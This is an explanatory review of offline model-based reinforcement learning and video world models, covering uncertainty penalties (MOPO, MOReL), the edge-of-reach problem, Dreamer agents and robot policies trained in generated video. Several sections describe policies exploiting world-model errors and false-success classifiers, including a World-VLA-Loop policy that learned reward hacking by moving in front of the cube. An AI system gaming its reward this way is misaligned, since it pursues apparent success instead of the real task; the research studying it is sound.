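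The tilted grip wins for any λ between about 0.17 and 1.87, but an engineer must know the real returns to find this range. Yu and colleagues advise a larger λ when u underestimates the model's error and a smaller one when u greatly overestimates it, but following this advice also requires some knowledge of the real error.

In MOPO's experiments, the penalty helped on some tasks and hurt on others. One test used recordings of HalfCheetah running, but changed the task to jumping as high as possible while running. MOPO's average return was 4,017. Without the penalty it was −981, with a standard deviation of 5,625 between runs. MBPO, which also has no penalty, reached 2,971, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. On recordings of ordinary running, removing the penalty made almost no difference to the average. On a Hopper dataset that included expert recordings, MOPO scored 24 on a scale where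 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert. MBPO scored 56 without the penalty, and a policy that imitated the recordings scored 112.

### Ending the rollout at unfamiliar actions

*MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) uses a stricter rule. A detector labels a state-action pair as known if it can guarantee that the model's error there is small, and as unknown otherwise. An unknown pair sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can't leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. If κ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards in HALT total −100. In the table above, a detector that labels any action with u over 0.2 as unknown would rule out closing beside the cube, and a threshold of 0.05 would also rule out the tilted grip.

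Kidambi and colleagues bound how much this caution can cost. If the model is accurate wherever the detector labels it known, and training finds the best policy under the rule, the loss compared with the best real policy is at most

2r_max/(1 − γ) · E[γᵀ]

where T is the number of steps before the best real policy first does something unknown, and E is the average. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns range from −100 to 100. If the best policy does something unknown after 10 steps, the possible loss is 90 per cent of that range. If it does so only after 300 steps, the possible loss is 5 per cent.

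*A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a practical detector that compares the predictions of every pair of models in an ensemble and rejects an action if the largest difference exceeds a threshold. Kidambi and colleagues report that MOReL matched or set the best published result in 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset, while the best earlier method did so in 5. These results may not isolate the effect of the HALT state, because *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that the state doesn't appear in the released code and that the penalty for halting differs from the published one. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the idea, sending unfamiliar transitions to an absorbing state with a reward of zero.

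Yu and colleagues see an advantage in their milder penalty, which lets a policy take a few uncertain actions and then return to familiar states. MOReL's rule forbids this. The arm, for example, might make one unusual movement to get around an obstacle and then grip as usual. The milder penalty also gives the policy more room to exploit the model's errors, because a large enough false reward can outweigh the penalty.

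### When the models share a mistake

All the members of an ensemble can make the same mistake, and their agreement makes the wrong prediction look reliable. If all five models wrongly predict that the cube will lift when the fingers close beside it, u for that action might be 0.02 instead of 0.40. The action then scores higher than both grips at every λ, so no penalty of this form can correct the choice.

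Models are likely to share mistakes when the recordings leave something out. Suppose that in the recordings, the cube was between the fingers every time they closed. Every model can then learn that closing the fingers makes the cube rise, and resampling the recordings doesn't help because no sample contains a miss. Adding models doesn't help much either. If half the variance in their errors is common to all the models, averaging five reduces the typical error to 77 per cent of a single model's, and averaging any number can't reduce it below 71 per cent.

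Yu and colleagues tested their estimate of u by replacing it with the model's actual error, which they could compute because the real environment was a simulator. The average return rose from 6,406 to 6,984 on the HalfCheetah running data but fell from 4,017 to 3,819 on the jumping task. Using the actual error gained little, which is some evidence that their estimate was adequate for these tasks. But the agent fully observes the states of these simulated robots, so the result is weak evidence about tasks with camera images of a cube behind a gripper.

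Real data can correct a shared mistake. An MBPO agent that learned to close its fingers beside the cube would try this on the real table and record the failure, which the next round of model training would include. An offline agent can't collect new data, so its recordings need to contain failed attempts from the start.

### Why a perfect model can make training fail

The penalties rest on the assumption that model error causes the failures in offline training. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and changing nothing else. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and similar methods all become zero, and the methods reduce to the same procedure. If model error were the only problem, performance should have improved.

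The table gives each robot's scores on three datasets, in the order medium, mixed and medium-expert. Medium recordings come from a partly trained policy. Mixed recordings come from all of training up to a certain level of performance, and medium-expert recordings combine medium data with data from a fully trained policy. MOBILE is a later penalty method, and RAVL is the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose.

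| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 75, 72, 108 | 72, 72, 85 | 76, 77, 109 |
| Hopper | 107, 104, 113 | 17, 72, 6 | 102, 101, 107 |
| Walker2d | 88, 90, 115 | 7, 8, 8 | 101, 86, 104 |

Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail" with true dynamics. This is true for Walker2d and two of the Hopper datasets, but scores on the medium and mixed HalfCheetah datasets barely changed.

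Sims and colleagues trace the failures to the end of the short rollouts. Suppose all recorded states have the gripper within 20 centimetres of the cube, each step can move it one centimetre, and rollouts last five steps. The gripper can then get more than 24 centimetres away only on the fifth step, when the rollout ends. The learning rule r + γV(s′) − V(s) corrects the value of the state the agent leaves, s, using the value of the state it enters, s′. The agent never leaves a state beyond 24 centimetres, so the rule never corrects that state's value. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states.

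If the value function happens to give one of these states a value of 10, the state before it soon gets about 9.9, and the policy starts to move away from the cube. Because a network's outputs for similar states tend to change together, raising the value of the earlier state can raise the value at the edge again, so the estimates keep climbing. In one of the tests with a learned model, value estimates passed 10 billion. False rewards from the model can't explain such values, because its rewards stayed below 10 per step, so with γ = 0.99 no real or imagined return could have exceeded 1,000.

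Sims and colleagues confirmed the cause in a simple environment where a point moves on a plane. They used the true dynamics and 10-step rollouts in a 30-step task. Performance improved at first, but the final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary state at the edge. When the researchers supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states, only 0.4 per cent of states during training, the policy learned the task.

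The practical remedy, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), trains several value functions, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state, s′. The estimates differ most at states where training never corrects them, so the lowest one tends to be pessimistic there. With learned models, RAVL performed about as well as MOBILE on most datasets.

This result suggests that the older penalties may have worked partly by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the recordings, where model uncertainty is also high, so a penalty on uncertainty can also keep the agent away from them. Sims and colleagues found correlations of 0.27 to 0.49 between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value functions. A more accurate model could therefore make such a method perform worse, by shrinking the penalty that had kept the agent away from these states. MOPO did fail on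 a Walker2d dataset as the researchers moved the learned model's predictions towards the true ones.

Model error still matters, though. Sims and colleagues note that edge-of-reach states cause most of the trouble on these standard tasks because learned models are already very accurate on them. On tasks with camera images, they got better results by keeping a penalty on ensemble disagreement alongside RAVL. MBPO is probably less vulnerable to edge-of-reach states when it can keep collecting real data, because a policy that heads for those states will visit them in the real environment, and later rollouts can start from there.

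### What caution rules out

A policy that avoids all unfamiliar states and actions can't discover better behaviour among them. MOPO's guarantee reflects this limitation. The learned policy's real return is at least that of any other policy π, minus 2λ times the total uncertainty π encounters in imagined rollouts. The guarantee is strong if a good policy stays mostly within familiar states and actions, but weak if the best behaviour lies far outside them.

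Yu and colleagues show that an agent can discover some behavior that isn't in its recordings. On the jumping task, the best recorded attempt had a return of 1,809, less than half of MOPO's. They also used recordings of Ant running straight ahead to train it to run at an angle. At 30 degrees, MOPO's average return was 2,531, above the best recorded attempt at 2,312. MOPO almost matched the best recorded attempt at 45 degrees and failed at 60 and 90 degrees. A penalty can let the policy go somewhat beyond the recordings, but it doesn't supply the missing information about what happens there.

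An agent with access to the real environment can instead be rewarded for seeking out uncertainty, as Sutton's Dyna agent was with its bonus for untried actions. The same u could be a bonus when the agent collects real data and a penalty when it trains in the model. A robot has to explore within safe limits, since trying an unfamiliar movement may damage the robot or the table.

### From small models to video

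Uncertainty penalties have been applied beyond the simulated benchmarks. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) trains a robot world model on its own rollouts and subtracts a MOPO-style penalty from the reward, for use on real robots. In their camera-image tests, Sims and colleagues used seven models to measure disagreement in the compact latent states of DreamerV2, an earlier Dreamer agent.

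These results don't establish that the penalties work in large video world models such as Genie. Training several copies of such a model would multiply an already large amount of compute. Measuring disagreement by differences in pixels could also penalise harmless variation, such as different wood grain on the table, while missing a hallucinated lift that appears in every model's video. Samples from a single diffusion model may differ only because the real outcome is random, and they may match when the model assigns high probability to a wrong outcome. Dreamer 4 instead penalises the policy for departing from demonstrated behaviour, which doesn't require an uncertainty estimate.

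## How do Dreamer agents learn useful behaviour from an imperfect model?

The standard Dreamer agents practise inside their world model in short rollouts that start from recorded moments, and a value function estimates the reward that would come after each rollout ends. They don't estimate where the model is wrong. The first three versions also keep acting in the real environment, which exposes many of the model's mistakes. Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft without acting in the game, so it needed other safeguards.

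### From recordings to imagined rollouts

*Dream to Control* (2019) introduced the first Dreamer agent, which could handle only continuous actions such as joint movements. Dreamer 2 surpassed human performance on Atari games. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents Dreamer 3, which uses one set of training settings for more than 150 tasks.

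Dreamer 3's latent state has two parts, a memory h that summarises the past and a code z for the current observation. After each real action, one network updates h from the previous state and the action. An encoder then computes z from h and the new observation. A third network, the predictor, estimates z from h alone.

Training on recordings moves the predictor's output towards the encoder's code and, with a tenth of the weight, the code towards the predictor's output. The second adjustment makes the codes easier to predict, but if it were too strong, it would remove all information about the scene from them. To prevent this, Dreamer 3 trains a decoder to reconstruct the observation from h and z, and it stops penalising the mismatch between prediction and code once the mismatch is small enough. Two further outputs predict the reward and whether the attempt continues.

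Dreamer encodes a real sequence from its stored experience and starts imagining from the resulting states. It then runs the same networks without the encoder. At each step, the policy chooses an action based on h and z, the memory updates, and the predictor's guess replaces the encoder's code. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the Dreamer 3 paper, lists a rollout length of 15 steps. For the robot arm and the cube, that would be 1.5 seconds. A training batch holds 16 sequences of 64 steps, giving 1,024 recorded moments to start from.

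### Adding up the imagined reward

A 15-step rollout covers only a small part of the return the agent is trained to maximise. With Dreamer 3's discount factor γ of 0.997, which Dreamer 4 also uses, 96 per cent of the return would come after the rollout ended if every step brought the same reward.

Dreamer could trust the value function after a single imagined step, or it could add up all 15 predicted rewards and use the value function only for the final state. The first choice relies more on the value function and the second more on the world model. The λ-return blends these two options with all the lengths in between:

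Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁]

At the last state of the rollout, R is simply V. The factor cₜ is 1 if the attempt continues and 0 if it has ended, and Dreamer 3 sets λ to 0.95. (The published formula numbers the time steps slightly differently.)

Take a rollout of only three steps in which the fingers close on the cube but don't yet lift it, so every reward is 0. The value function gives the three states after the start 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The program works backwards from the end:

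R₃ = 0.90

R₂ = 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.8973

R₁ = 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.8973) ≈ 0.8898

R₀ = 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.8898) ≈ 0.878

If the value function estimated the starting state's value at 0.60, the rollout went about 0.28 better than expected. Training then makes the first action more likely and moves the estimate towards 0.878. Dreamer 3 also scales down large returns and adds a small bonus for varied actions to keep the policy exploring.

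The first Dreamer agent updated its policy by calculating how a small change in each action would alter the imagined return, tracing the effect through the world model's equations. This method requires the model to accurately predict both the outcome and how small changes in the actions would affect it.

### What the short rollout leaves to the value function

The rollout in this example contained no reward, so the whole estimate came from the value function. If the fingers had actually closed beside the cube and the true value of the last state was 0, R₀ should have been 0.073, and the policy would have learned to avoid the action instead of repeating it.

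Short rollouts limit compounding error. Dreamer starts each one from an encoded real state, so it never uses its model to predict fifty steps ahead.

Smaller errors still add up in the value function, because each estimate depends on estimates for later states. Suppose every 15-step target is too high by an amount b. The value function learns the excess from this rollout, plus the discounted excess in the next stretch, and so on:

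b + γ¹⁵b + γ³⁰b + … = b/(1 − γ¹⁵)

With γ = 0.997 this is about 23b, so a bias of 0.01 per rollout grows to 0.23, ignoring the blending by λ. The sum grows with the effective horizon, but without the factor of L per step that makes long rollouts so unreliable.

A rollout also can't correct the value of its own last state, which requires another sequence to pass through a similar state and continue. If none does, the agent can run into the edge-of-reach problem that Sims and colleagues found in methods such as MOPO.

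Dreamer 3 trains its value function on recorded sequences as well as imagined ones, so its value estimates depend partly on rewards the agent actually received. The recorded sequences get 0.3 times the weight of the imagined ones. Hafner and colleagues added this training for environments whose rewards are hard to predict. They also set the reward and value outputs to zero at the start of training, because untrained networks could otherwise predict large rewards that delay learning.

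### How Dreamer 1 to 3 correct their mistakes

Dreamer 3 trains its world model, value function and policy while the agent keeps acting. If the policy learns in imagination to close the fingers beside the cube, it soon tries this on the real table, and the recording shows that the cube doesn't move. Each training batch takes the newest experience first and fills the remaining places from older recordings, so the world model quickly trains on the failure. Later imagined rollouts can then start from that moment.

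Dreamer's loop of collecting data with the current policy and retraining the model corrects overestimates better than underestimates. The policy tries actions that the model overrates, and the real results then correct the model. But it avoids actions that the model underrates, so it may never collect the data needed to correct those predictions. Two of Sutton's Dyna agents missed a new shortcut for this reason. Dreamer's bonus for varied actions helps, but it doesn't direct the agent towards the situations where the model is most uncertain.

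Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 3 in eight groups of tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes. It generally matched or beat methods that specialists had tuned for each group. In the mazes, it did better after 100 million steps than two strong agents without world models did after a billion. On a benchmark that allows only two hours of Atari play, another agent, EfficientZero, had the best score, though it reset the games differently.

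On two tasks, Dreamer performed better when it made more training updates for each real step. If imagined practice mainly taught the policy to exploit the model, extra practice on the same amount of real experience should eventually have hurt performance. However, the extra updates also improved the world model, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of more imagined practice.

Dreamer 3 was also the first algorithm to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks. It received a reward of 1 for each of 12 items leading up to the diamond. All ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and none of the three comparison methods found any. But Hafner and colleagues report that the agents obtained diamonds in only 0.4 per cent of episodes at the end of training. The game was also easier than ordinary Minecraft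 because blocks broke faster, single actions crafted whole items, and the agent received its inventory as a list of numbers.

### What replaces correction in Dreamer 4

Those 100 million steps amount to about 1,400 hours of play, much of it by a half-trained agent. Its mistakes are harmless in a game but may be unacceptable in a robot. Dreamer 4 instead learned from recorded human play. Hafner and colleagues used 90 per cent of the 2,541 hours of recordings for training and 10 per cent for testing. The policy did not play the real game until the final evaluation.

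In the first of three training stages, the world model learned to predict video. The second stage added a policy that imitates the players and a reward model that learns from the game's event log, which records events such as crafting a pickaxe. In the third, the policy was trained in imagined rollouts, using λ-returns much like Dreamer 3's.

The researchers had no new recordings to expose the model's errors, so they had to keep the policy near situations the model had learned about. Every imagined rollout starts from recorded play, so a rollout about mining iron can begin in a mine that a person had reached. Earlier Dreamers started many overlapping rollouts from each recorded sequence, but Dreamer 4 starts only one, which gives a wider variety of scenes and uses less memory. As before, the recorded start limits the model's errors only at the beginning of the rollout.

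During imagined practice, the researchers update only the policy and the value function. They freeze the large network that predicts frames, along with the reward model, so practice can't change the simulated game to make success easier. But freezing also preserves every mistake in these networks, and the policy can return to the same one throughout training. Hafner and colleagues found that updating the whole network gave small additional benefits, provided they continued to train it on its original tasks, so freezing mainly saves computation.

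A more direct restraint is the penalty for departing from imitated behaviour. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the imitating policy and compare the new policy with it at each imagined state:

penalty = 0.3 × Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

Here π(a) is the probability that the new policy gives to action a, and π₀(a) is the probability under the imitating policy. Suppose the new policy always closes the gripper. If the imitating policy closes it half the time, the penalty is 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.21. If the imitating policy closes it once in a thousand times, the penalty is about 2.1. The penalty discourages unusual actions without ruling them out. These include good actions that people seldom took, because the penalty depends on how unusual an action is, not on whether the model predicts its result correctly.

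The policy update also uses only the sign of the advantage, Rₜ − V(sₜ), and ignores its size, so a hallucinated gain of 100 gets no more weight than a real gain of 0.01. Hafner and colleagues chose this rule to give equal attention to tasks with different reward sizes. It probably also limits the damage from exaggerated values, but it doesn't help when the sign is wrong.

The last safeguard is to keep successful clips from being overrepresented in the frame predictor's training data. Half of the training clips come from the whole dataset, and half show a player completing one of 20 tasks, so that the policy has enough examples of success. The imitating policy learns from the successful half, while the frame predictor learns only from the other half. Suppose one in ten attempts to grip an object succeeds in the full recordings. If the predictor were trained equally on both halves, successes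 would make up 55 per cent of its examples, and it could learn to expect success from actions that usually fail.

### What imagined practice added in Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues evaluated the finished agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game, each in a new random world. The agent started with nothing, saw only the screen, and controlled the mouse and keyboard. They set each next task using a fixed list of 25 prompts, from chopping logs to mining a diamond, so the agent didn't have to work out the order itself.

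The most informative comparison is with the same agent before it practised in imagination, when it had learned only to imitate. The times are averages over successful episodes.

| Item | Success, imitation only | Success after imagined practice | Minutes, imitation only | Minutes after imagined practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.6% | 99.1% | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% | 8.9 | 6.7 |
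| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% | 17.2 | 12.4 |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% | 17.0 | 13.3 |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% | – | 20.7 |

Imagined practice helped most with the later items. Results for the early items barely changed, and their slight declines could be chance. The increase in episodes with an iron pickaxe, from 169 to 290, is far too large to be chance. The agent obtained diamonds in only seven episodes, so if episodes are independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.4 per cent. None of this accounts for variation between training runs.

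The agent was tested in the real game, so its gains can't be an artifact of the world model. This makes the result stronger evidence than SIMA 2's improvement in Genie 3 worlds, where the test environments were also generated. Practice in the world model made the agent faster and more successful, despite the model's short memory and unreliable inventory.

The world model helped even before the agent practised in imagination. An agent trained from scratch to imitate the same successful clips made an iron pickaxe in 0.6 per cent of episodes. Starting from the network that had learned to predict video raised this to 16.9 per cent, and imagined practice then raised it to 29.0 per cent. Much of the final performance therefore came from what the network learned about Minecraft by predicting video, and this benefit doesn't depend on accurate rollouts.

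The failures are harder to explain. The agent made an iron pickaxe in about 290 episodes but found a diamond in only seven of them. Lack of time is probably not the main cause, since successful agents had the pickaxe after 13 minutes on average. The agent may have learned bad habits for searching underground from the world model, or it may retrace its steps because its memory is short. The recordings may also contain too few diamonds, or the penalty may keep the policy too close to the behaviour of players who weren't looking for them. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge the short memory and unreliable inventory but don't trace failed episodes to particular causes.

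Two comparisons would help. The first is between the agent's success rate in imagined rollouts and its rate from the same starting points in the real game, much as Ha and Schmidhuber did for Doom. A large gap would suggest that the agent is exploiting errors in the world model or that the reward model is faulty. On the project page, Hafner and colleagues state that the reward model accurately recognises success in imagined scenes, but they illustrate this with videos and not an error rate. The second comparison is with agents trained without the penalty or on a different mixture of clips. The published tests of design choices measure video quality, so they don't show how much these safeguards contribute to the policy. The researchers suggest adding a small amount of corrective real experience in future.

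### When better predictions come with worse control

An engineer without access to the real environment also has to decide when to stop training the world model. The usual method is to set aside some recordings and choose the version of the model with the lowest validation loss on them. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection in RSSM World Models* (Smolyanskiy and Shock, 2026) found that a version chosen this way can control the agent badly.

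One study trained small Dreamer-type models on recordings of LunarLander, a simulated task of landing a craft gently on a pad. The main dataset held 872 human attempts, although some runs used scripted data. The study saved each model every five passes through the data, which gave 100 saved versions, or checkpoints, per training run. It tested each checkpoint by using it for planning. At every real step, the program tried 384 sequences of 25 actions in the model, refined the best ones over four rounds, and then carried out the first action of the best sequence.

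In five of eight training runs with identical code, the real return collapsed late in training while the validation loss kept improving. In one run that Smolyanskiy and Shock examined closely, the smoothed return peaked at 153 after 310 passes and collapsed after 380. Two runs with the same data, settings and random seed but different graphics cards ended with average returns of −32 and 158. None of eight runs collapsed on Reacher, a task in which a simulated arm moves to a target.

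"Collapse" here means a falling return. It is not model collapse, because the world models learned from recorded flights, not the output of earlier models.

Smolyanskiy and Shock looked for a warning sign that did not require landing the craft. They screened 108 summaries of the models' predictions and internal behaviour, and none passed a statistical test that corrected for the number tried. The best candidate had a correlation of 0.82 with the outcome in the first 17 runs, but its correlations were close to zero in 12 new ones. They also withdrew a claim, based on a single run in earlier versions of the paper, that their own measure could pick good checkpoints.

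The models all underestimate the penalty for a crash when they have to imagine it in advance. The actual penalty is 100 points. The reward model predicts a loss of about 80 when it receives the real observation of the crash, but only 7 to 10 when the crash is imagined. The planner therefore gives too little weight to crashing and mostly follows the small rewards for a slow, straight descent. This happened in healthy runs as well as collapsing ones, so it can't by itself explain why some runs collapsed.

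The collapse also concerns the planner, not a policy trained the way Dreamer trains one. Smolyanskiy and Shock did train such policies, using 15-step imagined rollouts from nine checkpoints of one run, but all nine came from before that run's collapse. The policy they selected averaged a return of 190 on 100 new landings, compared with 184 for a policy trained in the real environment with 65 times as much data, a difference that could be due to chance. The imagination-trained policy landed well in 70 attempts, compared with 49 for the other policy, but failed catastrophically in five, compared with one.

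Choosing that policy required real landings. It scored 217 on those landings but 190 on new ones, another case of the best-looking option being overrated. Smolyanskiy and Shock conclude that engineers should reserve a small number of real attempts for choosing between models. They tested one simple task that showed the problem and one that didn't, so their evidence can't establish how often larger models such as Dreamer 4 would fail this way. It does show that a falling validation loss doesn't rule the failure out.

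## What happens when robot policies are trained in video world models?

Training robot policies in video world models usually improves their performance on real robots. But the policies also learn from false successes, which are generated videos that show a task succeeding when the same actions would have failed in reality. How much a policy improves depends heavily on whether the world model was trained on failed attempts, especially that policy's own.

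### Practising on generated video

A VLA policy normally learns by imitating human demonstrations. If it strays from the demonstrated movements, it often can't recover, because the demonstrations don't show its mistakes. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained such policies further, entirely in generated video.

The video generator had already been trained on a large collection of robot recordings. These mostly showed successes and so provided little information about what failures look like. The generator was therefore fine-tuned on attempts by the imitating policy, including failed ones.

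During practice, the policy chooses eight actions based on the latest frames and the instruction. The video model generates the eight frames that should follow, and the policy uses them to choose its next eight actions. At the end, a success classifier acts as the reward model and labels the video 1 for success or 0 for failure.

The policy update compares a group of rollouts that start from the same frame. This method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and it gives each rollout an advantage of

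A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where R is the label. If four of eight rollouts lift the cube, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. Training makes the actions in the successful rollouts more likely and the others less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so Zhu and colleagues discard the group and generate another.

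This method needs no value function, but without one the rollout has to continue until the task succeeds or fails. That can take hundreds of frames in a robot task, so errors have much more time to compound than in Dreamer 3, which can stop a rollout after 15 steps.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, using a physics simulator in place of the real environment. The imitating policies succeeded in an average of 33.6 per cent of attempts. Practice in the video model raised this to 47.1 per cent with 128 recorded attempts per task for fine-tuning, and to 57.6 per cent with 1,280. Applying GRPO directly to the same number of attempts gave only 33.2 and 37.1 per cent. The policy also learned to lift a jammed part, realign it and try again, which the demonstrations never showed. On a real robot, which had to fit a square part onto a stick with 5 millimetres to spare, success rose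 from 53 to 70 per cent. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so the difference is only five successes.

### Where false success enters

If a policy closes the robot's fingers beside the cube, the attempt may still be counted as a success, either because the video model wrongly shows the cube being lifted or because the classifier mistakes a partly hidden cube for a lifted one.

The classifier in *WMPO* checks every stretch of eight consecutive frames and counts the whole attempt as a success if any stretch scores above a threshold. A video of 200 frames contains 193 such stretches. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly passing, and the errors were independent, about 18 per cent of failed attempts would count as successes. The true figure would be lower because the stretches overlap, but one wrongly passed stretch is still enough to make a failed attempt count as a success. Zhu and colleagues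 report that the classifier has an F1 score, which reflects both missed and false successes, above 0.95. That score applies to a fixed set of videos, whereas training favours whatever actions lead to videos that the classifier accepts.

False successes matter most when the policy is weak. Suppose the video model and classifier together correctly classify 90 per cent of real successes and 90 per cent of real failures. If a policy would lift the cube in 10 of 100 real attempts, it receives rewards for nine true successes and nine false ones, so half of the rewarded rollouts are wrong. If it would lift the cube in 80 attempts, it receives rewards for 72 true successes and two false ones.

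GRPO makes the problem worse because it gives rare successes more weight. If a false success is the only success among eight rollouts, its advantage is about 2.65, compared with 1 for each true success when four of the eight succeed. Without the false success, all eight rollouts would have failed, and Zhu and colleagues' method would have discarded the group. Instead, one hallucinated lift can produce a large policy update towards closing the fingers beside the cube.

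### Reducing drift over hundreds of frames

Zhou and colleagues designed WoVR assuming that the video model would hallucinate. They measured the model's drift on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot tasks, by comparing generated frames with 200 recorded sequences held out of training. They used LPIPS, which compares image features extracted by a neural network, with lower values meaning more similar images.

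| Length of rollout | WoVR | Video model used in *WMPO* |
|---|---|---|
| 128 frames | 0.047 | 0.069 |
| 256 frames | 0.063 | 0.082 |
| 512 frames | 0.091 | 0.105 |

In WoVR, a rollout four times as long has about twice the LPIPS error, so the error grows far more slowly than exponentially. But LPIPS, like FVD, can be low even when the rollout shows the wrong outcome, and the test covered only recorded attempts.

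WoVR is stable partly because its model receives the first frame of the attempt, along with the four latest ones, whenever it generates new frames. Without the first frame, the error after 512 frames rose from 0.091 to 0.133 in tests on one group of tasks, and objects drifted or disappeared. The first frame shows where everything stood at the start, which helps keep the table and the background constant, but it can't show later changes, such as whether a cube has left the table.

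The researchers also add slight noise to the recent frames during training, for the same reason as in Dreamer 4, but leave the first frame clean. Removing this noise raised the error after 512 frames to 0.099.

WoVR also starts some rollouts near the point where the policy tends to fail, such as when the robot's fingers are just above the cube. Like MBPO's stored states, these starts leave the model less to predict, but WoVR's rollouts still run long enough for the classifier to classify the outcome. Zhou and colleagues choose one such starting point per task instead of searching every recording for the best moment. Without these later starts, the success rate fell from 84.2 to 81.6 per cent on LIBERO's Spatial tasks and from 80.8 to 77.8 per cent on its Object tasks.

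### When imagined success pulls ahead

In the LIBERO experiments, Zhou and colleagues updated the world model once to account for changes in the policy. They first trained the model on 1,500 attempts by the imitation-trained policy, then added 1,000 attempts by the improved policy before a second round of practice.

The next table shows success rates for policies that began by imitating one demonstration per task. Every method that trained the policy further could use 2,500 "real" attempts, meaning attempts in LIBERO's own simulator, for each group of ten tasks.

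| Method | Average over four groups | Long tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5% | 13.8% |
| GRPO on real attempts | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| WMPO | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 35.8% |

WMPO improved the average but gained nothing on the long tasks, where errors have the most time to build up. GRPO on real attempts did poorly partly because 2,500 attempts are too few for it, so the table doesn't show that training in a world model is better than training in the environment itself. Better starting policies also left less room for improvement. WoVR raised the average from 88.1 to 96.0 per cent for policies that had imitated all the available demonstrations.

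Before the refresh, the policy's success in the world model could keep rising during training while its success in LIBERO lagged behind. After the refresh, the two agreed more closely. This suggests that some of the earlier apparent progress came from errors in the world model.

Another experiment tested whether the world model simply needed more data. On the Spatial and Object tasks, WoVR averaged 75.8 per cent with only the 1,500 attempts by the original policy. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the same policy raised the average to 77.5 per cent, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5 per cent. The improved policy's attempts show what really happens when the robot makes the movements it has learned in the world model, whereas the original policy mostly repeats movements already in the recordings.

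### Tests on two robot arms

Zhou and colleagues also tested the trained policies on a physical Franka arm, which had to put a banana on a plate, put bread in a toaster and open a drawer. Each method had 30 trials per task. The imitating policy succeeded in an average of 51.1 per cent of trials, WMPO in 64.5 per cent and WoVR in 80.0 per cent.

Those averages correspond to 46, 58 and 72 successes in 90 trials. WoVR's lead over WMPO is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but WMPO's lead over the imitating policy could be. WoVR's lead also varied by task: it put the banana on the plate 26 times and WMPO did so 17 times, but they opened the drawer 19 and 18 times. On the AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, the imitating policy averaged 15.5 per cent, WMPO 18.9 per cent and WoVR 28.9 per cent.

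For efficiency, the researchers did not refresh the world model in these robot experiments. Instead, they recorded attempts by versions of the imitating policy saved at different points in its training, to give the world model more varied behaviour to learn from. The robot gains therefore support the other parts of WoVR, while the evidence for refreshing the model comes from LIBERO.

### The policy that moved in front of the cube

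In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) updated a world model with a physical robot's attempts. In one task, which was to push a cube into a dustpan, the policy trained by imitation tended to push the cube at an angle and succeeded in 26.7 per cent of 30 trials.

After training in the first world model, the policy pushed less crookedly but had learned to move in front of the cube. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking and attribute it to the world model, which did not accurately represent how this movement would affect the cube. The policy's real-world success rate still rose to 40.0 per cent, so a policy can exploit errors in a world model while improving at the real task.

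They then recorded the new policy's real attempts, added them to the training data, and trained another world model. A policy trained in this second model reached 53.3 per cent success. It started from the original imitating policy, so it didn't have to unlearn the habit from the first round. On a second task, placing a cup on a plate, success rose from 13.3 to 36.7 and then to 50.0 per cent. Liu and colleagues show example videos of the hacking but don't report how often it happened, so it isn't clear how much of the second round's gain came from removing it.

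Their video model has an extra output that predicts the reward from the same internal representation it uses to generate the frames, so the system doesn't use a separate classifier. In a test on 50 attempts per task, the predictions matched the true outcome 94 per cent of the time for the cup but only 78 per cent for the cube, the task where the hacking appeared.

Liu and colleagues also included near-successes in the training data, such as a grip that misses by a small distance. Without these examples, the share of generated videos that showed the right outcome fell from 92 to 60 per cent on one LIBERO task, from 90 to 66 per cent on another, and from 90 to 54 per cent on a real-robot task. A model trained only on successes and obvious failures has little information about where the boundary between success and failure lies, and a half-trained policy makes many attempts close to that boundary.

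Liu and colleagues also tried a general vision-language model as the judge. Its verdicts matched the true outcome on 84 per cent of attempts at one LIBERO task but only 58 per cent at another, compared with 88 and 90 per cent for the built-in reward output. Yet a policy trained with such a judge did nearly as well on the two tasks tested, succeeding 93.9 and 88.0 per cent of the time, compared with 97.9 and 91.9 per cent with the built-in reward. A judge's average accuracy therefore only imperfectly predicts how well a policy will learn from it. They left out LIBERO's long tasks because the videos became too blurred after about 300 frames.

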